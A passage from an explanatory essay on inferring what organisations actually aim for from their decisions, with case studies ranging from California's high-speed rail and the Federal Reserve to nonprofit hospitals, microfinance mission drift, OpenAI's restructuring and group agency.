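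Norwegian road planning shows how difficult it can be to interpret a small weight. In *The Barely Revealed Preference behind Road Investment Priorities*, Fridstrom and Elvik (1997) studied how regional road officials ranked competing projects. Their version of the formula treats a ranking as a series of choices, first among all the projects and then among those left. In the Californian example, the probability of the order river, town, hill is the 41 per cent chance of choosing the river first, multiplied by the 57 per cent chance of then choosing the town over the hill, or about 24 per cent. Fridstrom and Elvik found that costs and benefits had a statistically significant effect on the rankings, meaning one unlikely to arise by chance, but that their importance was marginal.

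*Why don't cost-benefit results count for more?* (2016) starts from an even weaker relationship in Norway's national plan, where a project's ratio of benefits to costs was virtually uncorrelated with its chance of selection. Many Norwegian transport projects have estimated costs greater than their benefits, so the weak correlation can't be explained by officials having already removed all the bad projects and left only ones with similar value for money. A near-zero weight on the ratio could mean that officials had other aims or that they distrusted the estimates.

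### California's high-speed railway

When an organisation makes one large decision instead of hundreds of small ones, an analyst can compare the design it chose with others it could have chosen. Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) did this in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* for the high-speed railway planned between northern and southern California. In November 2008 the state's voters approved nearly $10 billion of bonds to start paying for it, with 52.6 per cent in favour. The planners had known for years that the project might have to go to a vote.

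The study estimated how much each of 7,866 census tracts (small areas used for counting the population) would gain from the railway. Its model covered commuting, leisure and business trips, and assumed that people chose between trains, cars and planes according to time and price. The researchers then compared these gains with the votes. An extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of expected local income added about one percentage point to the vote for the railway.

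Voters might have supported the railway for reasons other than local gains, such as political ideology. Fajgelbaum and colleagues therefore accounted for party membership and votes on similar proposals. They also used randomly placed stations along routes planners had considered years earlier, to isolate differences in gains that came from geography. Votes still responded to expected gains.

They then assumed that the planner had maximised an objective of this kind:

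weighted income gains + λ × votes in favour

where λ is the value of a vote. They could estimate limits on λ by moving stations in the model, for example to the next-largest urban area without one. Invented figures show how this works. If moving one station would add $30 million to incomes but lose 10,000 votes, and the planner didn't move it, a vote must have been worth at least $3,000. If moving another station would win 10,000 votes but cost $80 million in income, and the planner left that one alone too, a vote was worth at most $8,000.

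Fajgelbaum and colleagues found that the planners had a strong preference for votes and some preference for areas with more college graduates. A planner who ignored votes would have put many stations nearer the big cities, doubling the railway's projected economic gains. Preferences for votes accounted for nearly all the difference. The cities had more to gain from nearby stations, but most of their residents supported the railway anyway, so moving stations closer would have won few extra votes. With the usual S-shaped voting curve, a gain that raises support by one percentage point in an evenly divided tract raises it by only about 0.64 points in a tract with 80 per cent support.

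This estimate assumes that the planners predicted the effects roughly as the researchers' model does. The planners' 2008 forecasts were far too optimistic, but this hardly affects which tracts gain most. Using the official 2022 forecasts instead changes the size of the gains, but the correlation between the two sets of gains is 99 per cent. A mistaken belief about a particular region would be more serious. If the planners had wrongly expected the thinly populated Central Valley to boom, they would have put stations there even if they cared nothing for votes, and researchers using this method would still have concluded that they valued popularity.

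Which options the organisation had is also debatable. The proposition required stations in the Central Valley, Sacramento and several other regions, allowed no more than 24 in total, and set a maximum journey time of two hours and 40 minutes between San Francisco and Los Angeles. These were limits for an engineer at the rail authority but choices for the legislature that put the proposition on the ballot. An analyst who includes designs that only the legislature could have permitted is estimating the objective of the state government as a whole.

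A planner could value votes without caring about popularity. Someone who wanted only the economic gains would still have needed a majority to get even the most productive design built, and the proposition passed by a small margin. One way to separate the two motives would be to look at similar railways that didn't need a referendum. Planners who wanted votes only to win a referendum should place those stations for the economic gains alone.

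### The Federal Reserve's inflation target

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, first announced a numerical inflation target, 2 per cent, in January 2012. Many economists believed that it had been aiming for about that rate all along. Shapiro and Wilson (2021), in *Taking the Fed at its Word*, estimated the earlier target from the tone of the committee's private meetings. The baseline period differs between versions of their paper, and is 2000 to 2011 in the January 2021 version.

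Economists often describe a central bank's aims with a loss function, a score that the bank wants to keep low. In its standard form,

L = (π − π\*)² + φ(u − u\*)²

where π is inflation and π\* is the target. The second squared term is the gap between unemployment and its normal level, and φ is how much the bank cares about that gap. Shapiro and Wilson assumed that the committee's members speak more negatively when the loss is greater. They measured the negativity of each speaker's words and compared it with the inflation forecasts that the staff had prepared at the time. They also allowed for some members being habitually gloomier than others.

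The estimated target, π\*, is the value of π at which the resulting curve is lowest. If negativity is proportional to (π − π\*)², expanding the square gives a term in π² and a term in π. If the estimates of these terms are 0.4π² − 1.2π, negativity is lowest when π is 1.2 ÷ (2 × 0.4), or 1.5 per cent.

The estimated target was about 1.5 per cent. Inflation averaged close to 2 per cent in those years, so the committee would have been achieving a 2 per cent target but usually overshooting one of 1.5 per cent. At a meeting in September 2006 the chairman, Ben Bernanke, joked that the committee had become "de facto inflation targeters" with a 1.5 per cent goal.

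*Estimating the Revealed Inflation Target* inferred the target from interest rates and put it at around 3 per cent in the early 1980s and 3 to 4 per cent in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The target fell only after the 1990–91 recession had brought inflation down, and it rose to between 2 and 3 per cent over 2001–2004. That is higher than the average of 1.5 per cent that Shapiro and Wilson found for a period that includes those years.

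Some of the gap may come from what the interest-rate method has to assume about the economy. A common formula for how central banks set rates, the Taylor rule, is

interest rate = r\* + π + ½(π − π\*) + ½(output gap)

where r\* is the "natural" interest rate after inflation, which neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down, and the output gap is how far production is above its normal level. Suppose inflation is 2 per cent, the output gap is zero and the committee sets the rate at 4.25 per cent. A natural rate of 2 and a target of 1.5 fit this decision exactly, and so do a natural rate of 2.5 and a target of 2.5. Nobody can observe the natural rate directly, and an error of half a point in it moves the estimated target by a whole point.

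The committee may also set rates for reasons unrelated to its preferred level of inflation. *Estimating the Revealed Inflation Target* suggests that the rise over 2001–2004 could have been a response to the danger of rates reaching zero, where the committee could no longer cut them in the usual way. Members who cut rates early as insurance would seem to want more inflation even if their target hadn't changed. Rates did reach zero in 2008 and stayed there until 2015, so they revealed little about what the committee would have preferred.

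Shapiro and Wilson's approach doesn't require a model of the economy, but it assumes that committee members mean what they say. The members aren't speaking in complete privacy, because the committee publishes its transcripts after about five years. Shapiro and Wilson checked their results in several ways. Members who had said explicitly that they favoured a target of 1.5 per cent spoke most positively when inflation was about 1.5 per cent, and those who had favoured 2 per cent did so when it was about 2 per cent. A simple Taylor rule also fitted the committee's interest-rate decisions better with a target of 1.5 per cent than with one of 2 per cent, which gave the wrong sign for the response to inflation.

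The assumption of a stable goal is weaker here. Some members moved their target from 1.5 to 2 per cent during the recession that began in 2007, and Shapiro and Wilson found a target of 2.0 when they analysed the minutes of meetings after 2011. An average can also hide disagreement. If half of a committee wanted 1 per cent and the other half wanted 2, their combined negativity would be lowest at 1.5, which none of them wanted.

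Another surprise in the transcripts was that unemployment and similar signs of a weak economy had little effect on the members' tone. Output growth and recent stock market returns had much more. The members may have cared about growth and share prices for their own sake, or as early signs of future unemployment. Shapiro and Wilson also tried longer-range forecasts of growth and economic weakness, and growth still had more effect, which is some evidence that members valued it directly.

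### Football clubs in England and Spain

In the earlier example of two football clubs, a club's aims affected how many star players it signed. *Goal! Profit maximization and win maximization in football leagues* (Garcia-del-Barrio and Szymanski, 2006) estimated how real clubs in the English and Spanish leagues responded to one another between 1994 and 2004. In both the short and long term, the clubs' choices were closer to what a club would do to win than to what it would do to make money.

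A study like this compares a club's actual choice with the best choice for each possible aim, given what its rivals do. In an invented example, a club that spends £w million on players takes in £12√w million. To make the most profit, it should spend £36 million, which brings in £72 million. To win as many matches as possible without making a loss, it should spend £144 million, which brings in the same amount. If it actually spends £130 million, the aim of winning clearly explains its spending better than the aim of profit.

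However, that conclusion depends on the club understanding its own finances. Imagine an owner who wants only profit but thinks that revenue will be 20√w million. He spends £100 million and expects a profit of £100 million, but makes only £20 million. An analyst who knows the true revenue would wrongly conclude that the owner mainly wanted trophies, because £100 million is nearer to £144 million than to £36 million.

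Over ten seasons, an owner ought to notice such an error and cut spending. If he sees the accounts every year and still spends £100 million, it is harder to believe that he only wants profit. A change of owner would complicate this, because the ten years of data might then reflect two different goals as well as learning.

### When governments paid hospitals more for poor patients

A sudden change in circumstances can distinguish between aims that normally lead to the same behaviour. The economist Mark Duggan used such a change in a study of Californian hospitals published in 2000. At the start of the 1990s, the state began paying extra to hospitals that treated a large share of poor patients. Duggan compared how for-profit, nonprofit and public hospitals responded.

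Nonprofit hospitals responded to the money as strongly as for-profit ones. Both attracted more of the poor patients whom public insurance had made profitable, many of whom had previously gone to public hospitals. Public hospitals responded much less. Duggan attributed this to local governments cutting their own support when a public hospital received more from the state, which left the hospital with little to gain.

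A charity would treat more insured poor patients if someone offered to pay, so doing this doesn't by itself show that a nonprofit wants money. Better evidence is that the nonprofits mostly added the income to their financial assets instead of spending it on care for the poor. Duggan concluded that they were no more altruistic than for-profit hospitals. A defender could say that the nonprofits were saving for later charity. One could test this by checking whether they spent the savings on free care when times were hard.

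### Fixed costs and California's earthquake rules

Higher payments for poor patients change which services are profitable, so even a hospital interested only in profit should respond. A change in fixed costs, which don't depend on the services a hospital provides, gives a sharper test of whether it maximises profit. If a hospital's income from a mix of services b is I(b) and its fixed cost is F, its profit is I(b) − F. Raising F lowers the profit from every mix by the same amount, so the most profitable mix stays the same. A profit maximiser should keep the same services or, if it can no longer make a profit, close.

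A fixed cost can change a manager's decisions if the manager has aims other than income. In *Cost Versus Control*, Dalton and Warren (2015) describe a manager who will give up some income to run a hospital in a particular way. A nonprofit's manager can't take profits home, but can spend them on permitted things such as free care or better working conditions. Each extra dollar spent this way is worth less to the manager than the last. A fixed cost uses up some of this money, so the remaining dollars matter more and the manager becomes less willing to sacrifice income.

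Suppose a hospital's doctors enjoy running prestigious specialist units that lose money. The hospital's manager gives half a point to each unit and √q points to having q million dollars left to spend.

| Units | Income before fixed costs ($ million) | Points with fixed costs of $3 million | Points with fixed costs of $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 3.61 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 15 | 3.96 | 3.15 |
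| 2 | 12 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.50 | can't pay its costs |

The manager runs two units at first and closes one when fixed costs rise by $5 million. A profit maximiser would run none in either case.

California imposed a fixed cost of this kind on its hospitals after the 1994 Northridge earthquake, which left several of them unusable. According to Chang and Jacobson (2009), *Using Cap-and-Trade to Regulate Hospitals' Provision of Essential Services*, a new law gave hospitals until 2008, or 2013 with an extension, to strengthen or replace buildings at risk of collapse. About 40 per cent of hospital buildings were in this category. By 2030, every general hospital building would have to be usable after a strong earthquake. One estimate put the total cost at $45 billion to $110 billion, and the state offered no direct financial help.

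Chang and Jacobson compared hospitals in the same county according to how strongly the ground was likely to shake. Comparing hospitals with bad buildings to hospitals with good ones could have been misleading, because those with bad buildings might already have been short of money. The expected shaking can vary a good deal over short distances, and most of the hospitals had chosen their sites between 1940 and 1970, when people knew much less about earthquake risk, so the risk at a site is fairly close to random.

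In a 2011 companion study, the same two economists used the law to test what nonprofit hospitals maximise. As the theory predicts, for-profit hospitals didn't change their services in response to the cost. Nonprofits at riskier sites expanded profitable services, such as intensive care for newborns, while public hospitals provided less charity care.

The nonprofits' response counts against two simple accounts of their aims. If they had been maximising profit and were nonprofit only in name, they would already have been providing the most profitable mix of services. If they had cared only about free care, they would have earned as much as they could from everything else to pay for it, so they would also have had no profitable services left to add. The response fits better with managers who had been giving up some income for perquisites, meaning non-cash benefits such as prestige or pleasant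 working conditions.

This is compatible with Duggan's finding that nonprofits respond to payments much as for-profits do. A manager who values both money and prestige will treat more patients of a kind that has become profitable. The same manager will give up some prestige when a large bill arrives, which a manager interested only in money can't do.

Dalton and Warren studied hospital outsourcing in the same state. Outsourcing can save money, but the hospital loses some control over how the work is done. Between 1996 and 2008, for-profit hospitals outsourced 25.7 per cent of the non-physician costs of an average service, compared with 18.9 per cent at nonprofits. Nonprofit and public hospitals that faced large earthquake costs outsourced about as much as for-profits, while those with small costs continued to outsource less.

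Their model can't explain why managers want control, because a manager who keeps a service in-house to protect poor patients and one who does so to please the surgeons would both outsource it when money became scarce. But compared with for-profits, nonprofits were especially reluctant to outsource services that used a lot of doctors' time, and there was no significant difference for services that used little of it. Public hospitals were especially reluctant to outsource work that needed many staff. This suggests that doctors have particular influence in nonprofits and that public managers are under pressure to protect jobs, though nonprofit managers might also keep medical services in-house because they think control over those services matters most to patients.

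The fixed-cost test can fail if the cost isn't fixed. Most Californian hospitals chose to rebuild rather than strengthen their old buildings. A new building might make a scanner or an intensive care unit cheaper to run, and even a pure profit maximiser would then offer more of those services. A for-profit hospital that couldn't borrow might also change its services to avoid running out of cash, like the firms with almost empty reserves in Dutta and Radner's model. An analyst who assumed it could borrow freely would wrongly conclude it wanted something besides profit.

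Earthquake risk also has to be unrelated to other things that affect what hospitals do. Chang and Jacobson found no significant relationship between risk and most of the characteristics they checked, including a hospital's ownership, its age and whether it had an emergency department. The two exceptions both concerned poverty. A hospital with one standard deviation more risk was 11 percentage points less likely to have been in a county scheme for treating the poor in 1996, and the share of people living in poverty near it had grown by almost 6 percentage points more during the 1990s. If a hospital at a risky site later changed how much free care it gave, the reason might have been its poorer neighbours rather than its managers' aims.

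## Founders' stated goals and what their organisations did

Economists who estimate a hospital's objective from its decisions usually assume that the objective stayed the same. Sociologists have more often studied organisations whose objectives seem to have changed, by comparing the founders' stated goals with what their successors did.

### Official and operative goals

The usual terms for this comparison come from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who distinguished official goals from operative goals in 1961. An organisation's official goals are the general purposes in its charter, annual reports and public statements. Its operative goals are the ends it pursues through its actual policies. Perrow called official goals "purposely vague and general". They leave out how the organisation will choose between ways of reaching a goal, and which goal comes first when two conflict. OpenStax's *Goals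 or Outcome Statements*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a university that wants to be "the school of first choice". Readers can't tell from this goal whether the university will spend a large gift on scholarships or on a stadium.

Perrow's main example was the American nonprofit hospital. He argued that operative goals depend on which task is hardest at the time, because the people who can do it gain power. A new hospital needs money and the community's approval, which its trustees can secure. As medicine becomes more technical, the hospital relies more on its doctors. Once it has many specialised departments, it relies on administrators to coordinate them. The hospital's policies may change each time a different group gains power, even if its charter stays the same.

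### Simon's constraints

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who studied decision-making, doubted that an organisation's decisions usually have a single goal. In a 1964 article he argued that managers look for a course of action that satisfies a set of constraints, and that the whole set describes the organisation's goal better than any single constraint does. Simonsen, in *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, quotes an example from Simon's earlier work. A park foreman divides his time among cutting grass, planting, mending roads and clearing up. He has to meet standards of appearance, cleanliness and usefulness for recreation within a budget. It would be arbitrary to call any one of these the goal of the park.

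Simon also discussed the problem of mixing animal feed, illustrated here with invented figures. Maize costs $200 a ton and is 10 per cent protein, while soya meal costs $400 a ton and is 50 per cent protein. A company that wants the cheapest feed with at least 18 per cent protein will use one part soya to four parts maize, at $240 a ton. A company that wants as much protein as possible for $240 a ton will make the same feed. We could call cost the goal and protein the constraint, or the other way round, and we couldn't tell from the recipe which was right.

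A change in prices would show how the two companies differ. If soya meal rises to $450, the first company keeps its recipe and pays $250 a ton, while the second keeps to $240 and lets the protein fall to 16.4 per cent.

Managers who face the same constraints may behave differently because they start their search for a plan in different places. One hospital manager looks for ways to recruit doctors and then checks whether the hospital can afford them, while another looks for savings and then checks whether enough doctors remain. They may choose different acceptable plans and so appear to have different goals.

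If Simon is right, an organisation can move far from its founders' aim without anyone rejecting that aim. The aim may remain one constraint while managers add others, such as a limit on debt or a promise to a union, until few of the founders' plans satisfy them all.

### Michels on the German Social Democrats

In its 1891 programme, the German Social Democratic Party looked forward to the end of capitalism. In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels, a sociologist and disappointed former member, argued that the party's leaders had become more concerned with preserving it than with ending capitalism.

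In his account, the change began with growth, because a mass party needed newspapers, funds and full-time officials. Many officials had been manual workers who couldn't easily go back to a factory after years at a desk, so their income and social standing came to depend on the party. The government had banned the party's organisations between 1878 and 1890 and might do so again, which gave officials good reason to avoid provoking it.

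The party's later conduct fits this account. In 1905 its congress accepted the mass strike as a political weapon, but a year later its leaders in effect agreed not to call one without the trade unions' consent. In August 1914, after years of denouncing militarism, its members of parliament voted to finance the war.

Neither decision proves that the officials were protecting their jobs. Union leaders thought that a mass strike would fail, and many socialists believed in 1914 that Germany was defending itself against Russia. The 1891 programme also included demands that the party could pursue under capitalism, such as an eight-hour day. A party that concentrated on these demands was neglecting the other half of its stated goal, perhaps because its voters cared less about it.

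Michels is best known for concluding that a few leaders come to control every large organisation, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. The law covers who makes the decisions but not what they decide, so a small group of leaders could still be more faithful to the founders' aims than the members are.

### Selznick on the Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. It was an unusual federal agency in a region suspicious of federal power, and its leaders promised to work through local institutions. Philip Selznick studied the TVA's files and interviewed its staff in the early 1940s, and in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) he described what the agency gave up in exchange for local support.

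The authority handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges. The colleges' advisers worked closely with the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decision-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence.

The outsiders then influenced what the authority did. It had planned to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs and keep them for the public, but its agricultural staff wanted the land to stay in private hands, and it switched to buying as little as possible. The agricultural staff also opposed the Farm Security Administration, a federal agency that helped poor tenant farmers. The programme largely passed over the region's Black colleges.

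Selznick's evidence is stronger than Michels's in one respect, because he could trace particular policies to particular people. But one of the TVA's first three directors, Harcourt Morgan, had been president of the University of Tennessee and already shared the colleges' views. Some of the apparent later change of goal was therefore a disagreement among the founders. The authority also went on building dams and selling cheap electricity, with help from the allies it had made through the farm programme. Its directors may have thought this trade-off worthwhile, though the tenant farmers who lost out had no say in it.

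### Merton on rules that become ends

An organisation's conduct can also move away from its aim when nobody has much to gain from the change. Merton (1957) argues in *Social Theory and Social Structure* that a bureaucracy needs its officials to behave predictably, so it encourages more devotion to the rules than the work strictly requires, as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load requires. Officials then come to value the rules for their own sake, a process Merton called the displacement of goals. They apply the rules even in situations that the people who wrote them never imagined, where the devotion that usually makes the office efficient causes it to fail.

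His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared his intention to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. He then went to Antarctica on an American ship as a member of Byrd's American expedition and lived at its base, Little America. The naturalisation bureau ruled that he had been out of the country. The bureau explained that treating the base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question.

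Merton took the case from a short news report, which doesn't show what the officials valued. They may have thought the result absurd but had no legal power to change it. One could find out by giving them that power. They would grant Balchen his papers if they had merely been obeying the law, but would look for another reason to refuse if the residence rule had become an end in itself for them.

Promotion by seniority and the promise of a pension encourage officials to be cautious, but Merton thought that self-interest alone does not fully explain their resistance to change. They also take pride in their routines. He compared them with pickpockets, who enjoy pulling off a difficult theft despite the added risk.

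### Sills on the polio foundation

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. Its volunteers collected small donations through the March of Dimes, and it paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. In April 1955 researchers announced that Salk's vaccine worked.

David Sills was then studying the foundation's volunteers. In *The Volunteers* (1957), he reported that many of them valued the foundation for more than its fight against polio, and argued that its network of local chapters could serve another purpose. In 1958 the foundation announced that it would take up birth defects and arthritis. It is now called the March of Dimes and works on the health of mothers and babies.

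The same decision would have made sense to someone who cared only about sick children, so it is weak evidence that the foundation's real goal had always been its own survival. The foundation had a well-known name and experienced fundraisers in most of the country, and a new charity for birth defects would have needed years to build both. Better evidence of a survival goal would be a record showing that the leaders never considered closing, or that they turned down a merger that would have helped more children.

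### Telling the changes apart

In 1952 the United States had almost 58,000 cases of polio, the most it had ever recorded. The foundation was paying for the research that led to the vaccine three years later, but someone judging it by its results in 1952 might have concluded that it had lost interest in preventing the disease. As with the closed emergency department, it helps to ask what the organisation would do if circumstances changed.

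| | What happens | A change that would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The organisation's own people gradually give more weight to something else | Offer it an easy way to pursue the stated goal, and see whether it declines |
| Capture | Outsiders gain influence and conduct moves towards what they want | Remove their influence, and see whether the old policy returns |
| Replacement after success | It largely achieves its goal and adopts another | Let the original problem come back, and see how it divides its money |
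| Plain failure | It keeps trying and doesn't succeed | Supply the missing money, staff or knowledge, and see whether results improve |

Michels and Merton describe drift, while Selznick describes the capture of only part of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The categories can overlap, because an agency that keeps failing may turn to powerful outsiders for help.

### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its certificate of incorporation committed it to benefiting the public and to sharing its technology openly "when applicable". In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors up to 100 times their investment, according to Down To Earth's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed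 the change on condition that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it, claiming that the founders had agreed to keep it a nonprofit. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), OpenAI denied any binding agreement and said that advanced AI required vast funding. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had departed from its founding purpose. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), Musk's competition claims were still pending months later, and he had not yet filed the appeal he had announced.

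### Studies of many lenders

Case histories can't show how often organisations depart from their aims, because sociologists are more likely to write a book about an organisation that changed in striking ways than about a charity that opened a soup kitchen in 1950 and still runs it. To find out how common such changes are, researchers need many organisations with similar aims and some measure of how well each has kept to them.

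Microfinance lenders make very small loans to people whom ordinary banks won't serve. Many began as charities, and some later became businesses. When the Mexican lender Banco Compartamos sold shares to the public in 2007, a handful of people made $450 million. Muhammad Yunus, who founded the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, had warned that better-off borrowers crowd out poorer ones in any lending scheme, which people in the industry call mission drift.

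Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, looked for mission drift among 379 lenders in 74 countries, using data from 1998 to 2008. The data came from rating agencies and are therefore more reliable than the lenders' own reports. The main measure was average loan size, since poorer people usually borrow less. They also looked at how much lending went to groups, rural areas and women. Lending to groups matters because members vouch for one another, so people without property can borrow.

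They found no drift in the industry as a whole. Older lenders didn't make larger loans than younger ones, and average loans didn't grow over the period even though income per head in developing countries almost doubled. Group and rural lending increased. The exception was that lenders reported less of a preference for women.

Mersland and Strøm did find that a lender's average loan tends to rise with its profit per client and its costs per client. A simplified version of their formula, leaving out savings deposits and risk, shows why:

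average loan = (profit per client + running costs per client) ÷ lending margin

The lending margin is the difference between the interest rate a lender charges and the rate at which it could borrow. In an invented example, a lender with a margin of 20 per cent spends $40 a year on each client and makes a profit of $10, so its average loan has to be $250. If it wants a profit of $20, the average must rise to $300. But if it cuts its costs to $30 and keeps the $10 profit, the average can fall to $200. In their data, costs had a stronger effect on loan size than profit did, and they suggest that falling costs offset the pressure to make larger loans.

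A lender's loans may therefore grow because it wants more profit or because it is inefficient. Yunus warned about the first. The second is closer to failure, since a lender with high costs may want to serve poor people but be unable to afford it.

Individual lenders could have drifted even if the average did not, for example if half moved towards richer clients and half towards poorer ones. The mix of lenders also changed, and Mersland and Strøm note that those making smaller loans may have entered the data later. The study covers most lenders for only about four years each, compared with decades in Michels's history. All the lenders had asked for a rating, usually to attract outside money. If commercial pressure causes drift, one would expect to see it in this group, although lenders hoping to attract charitable investors also had a reason to keep their loans small.

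Average loan size is also an imperfect measure of whether a lender still serves the poor. Suppose a lender has 100 clients who borrow $100 each, then adds 100 who borrow $500 each. Its average loan triples, though it hasn't turned away any poor clients. The average also rises when the original clients prosper and borrow more, which is what the founders hoped for. Armendáriz and Szafarz argue that one has to start with the lender's own description of its mission. A lender that promised to reduce poverty might deliberately serve some richer clients and use the profit to lend to poorer ones.

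Other studies do report drift. *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009) used data on 600 lenders in 84 countries and found signs of drift among those that were quickly becoming commercial. Their average loan size rose as their mix of clients changed. The data cover only 2007, so it is hard to tell how any one lender changed.

A newer study, *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, compared lenders that aimed for profit with those that didn't, using data on 2,102 lenders in 114 countries between 2002 and 2016. After allowing for size and other differences, the commercial lenders had about four times as many borrowers but weren't significantly more profitable. They also made larger loans, a sign of mission drift according to the study.

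That last result is weak. The study divides each lender's average loan by the country's income per head. The estimated difference between commercial and nonprofit lenders is 1.38, almost twice the average of 0.75 for all lenders. The 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero, running from about −0.1 to 2.9. A few lenders with very large loans may have influenced the estimate, since the highest figure in the data is about 113 times income per head. Mersland and Strøm had left out loans above $10,000 for this reason. The newer study's other measure of how well lenders reach poor people showed no significant difference.

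Even a reliable difference wouldn't be enough to show drift, because some commercial lenders may have aimed at shopkeepers rather than the very poor from the day they opened. It is better to compare the same lender before and after it becomes a business, but the results of such comparisons are mixed. Mersland and Strøm report that a 2004 study of 39 lenders that had made the change found that they hadn't drifted from their mission. The newer study cites work from 2017 which found that such lenders tended to make larger loans than charities did.

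### Hospitals and unions that changed course

In 2014 Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha published a similar before-and-after study of American hospitals. They compared 237 hospitals that had become for-profit between 2003 and 2010, a change many people would expect to alter a hospital's operative goals, with 631 similar hospitals that hadn't. The converted hospitals' finances improved, but their death rates, quality of care and share of patients who were poor or from minorities didn't change relative to the others. The study covers only a few years after each conversion, and some of the hospitals may have stopped putting the poor first long before they changed their legal form.

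Organisations can also return to an earlier aim. In 2000 Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman published a study of local trade unions in northern California, where many officials had concentrated on serving existing members and largely given up recruiting new ones. Some locals began organising workers again, usually after a crisis brought in new leaders, with support from the national union and from staff with experience in other protest movements. Voss and Sherman chose the locals partly because they had changed, so the study shows that Michels's process can be reversed, but not how often this happens.

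### Charters, endowments and purpose trusts

Some founders try to prevent such changes by law. If a charity is a trust, American courts will generally alter its purpose only if the original has become unlawful, impossible or nearly impossible. The wording of a purpose can therefore stay the same for a very long time. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares to help the needy and support other charitable causes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. The shares were eventually worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The foundation managing the money asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, but a court refused in 1986.

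The restriction served Buck's wishes if she cared about Marin itself. But if she cared about people in need and named Marin only because she lived there, the court was enforcing a rule at the expense of its purpose, much as Merton's naturalisation officials did.

Courts sometimes let an organisation depart from its founder's instructions. Albert Barnes, a collector who died in 1951, required his paintings to stay exactly where he had hung them, in a gallery outside Philadelphia. The trustees later said that they couldn't afford to remain there. A judge allowed a move in 2004, and the collection reopened in the city in 2012, in rooms that reproduce the old arrangement. Somebody also has to bring a breach to court. This is usually a state attorney general, whose office is thinly staffed.

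An endowment protects an organisation by making it less dependent on customers and donors. Its managers can keep to an unfashionable purpose, but they can also ignore complaints that they have abandoned it. In 2006 John Core, Wayne Guay and Rodrigo Verdi published a study of American nonprofits with much larger endowments than their activities seemed to need. These organisations spent less on their charitable programmes than other nonprofits did and paid their executives more. Their programmes grew no faster, so they weren't saving for expansion. The study can't show that the money caused the behaviour, since managers who care less about the mission may also be the ones who build up reserves.

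A founder can also give control of a company to a foundation or to a purpose trust, a trust set up to carry out a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. In 2022 the owners of Patagonia, an American clothing company, put all its voting shares into a trust meant to preserve the company's values. It is too early to judge the result.

Denmark has much longer experience, because foundations control several of its largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that Danish companies owned by foundations changed owners less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. But a company can survive by dropping whatever its founder cared about, so these results are better evidence of stability than of faithfulness to the founder's purpose. Founders who choose such an arrangement may also take more care over their successors, which makes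 it hard to tell how much the legal form contributes.

Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, distrusted permanent endowments. He created a fund that helped build thousands of schools for Black children in the South, and he required it to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund spent the last of its money and closed in 1948.

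## When a group can be judged as an agent

Julius Rosenwald's fund closed before the deadline he had set. One could say that the fund followed its founder's instructions, although its trustees made all the decisions. Philosophers disagree about whether the fund in that sentence is an agent in addition to the trustees. A group agent is a group whose conduct is well explained by treating it as one agent with its own beliefs and goals. If group agents exist, it may make sense to blame a company as well as the people in it.

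### List and Pettit on voting about premises

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. A group that keeps contradicting itself can't meet this standard, so the discursive dilemma is a problem for any group that settles every question by majority vote.

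One solution is to vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion from them. The court in the earlier example, where a majority accepted each premise, would then find the defendant liable, even though only one judge believed the defendant was liable.

List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgement on a proposition can't generally be a function of its members' judgements on that proposition. Suppose a second court also has one judge who thinks the defendant liable, but the other two think there was neither a contract nor a breach. This court will find the defendant not liable. The judges' opinions on liability are the same in both courts, so the verdicts differ only because their opinions on the premises differ. List and Pettit conclude that a group can have attitudes of its own, though these depend entirely on the members' attitudes taken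 together.

Voting on premises can produce decisions that nobody wants. The three employees who each doubted a different reason for buying a safety guard would buy it, although all three were against it. The result also depends on which questions count as premises. If the court votes on the contract and on liability, it will find that there was a contract but no liability. It must then conclude that there was no breach, although two of the judges think there was.

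Members may also vote dishonestly. Judge 1 believes that there was a contract but no breach. If she cares mainly about the verdict, she can vote that there was no contract, and the court will then find the defendant not liable. The court will also have ruled that there was no contract, even though two of its three judges believe there was one. Moen argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that such voting can give groups false beliefs, and that treating them as agents then doesn't help us explain or predict what they do.

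A defender can reply that people also have false beliefs, and that we still use those beliefs to predict their actions. Once the court has ruled that there was no contract, we can expect it to refuse to enforce any of the contract's other terms. Moen's objection is stronger when we want to predict the ruling itself, because then we need to know what each judge wanted.

### Tollefsen on interpreting organisations

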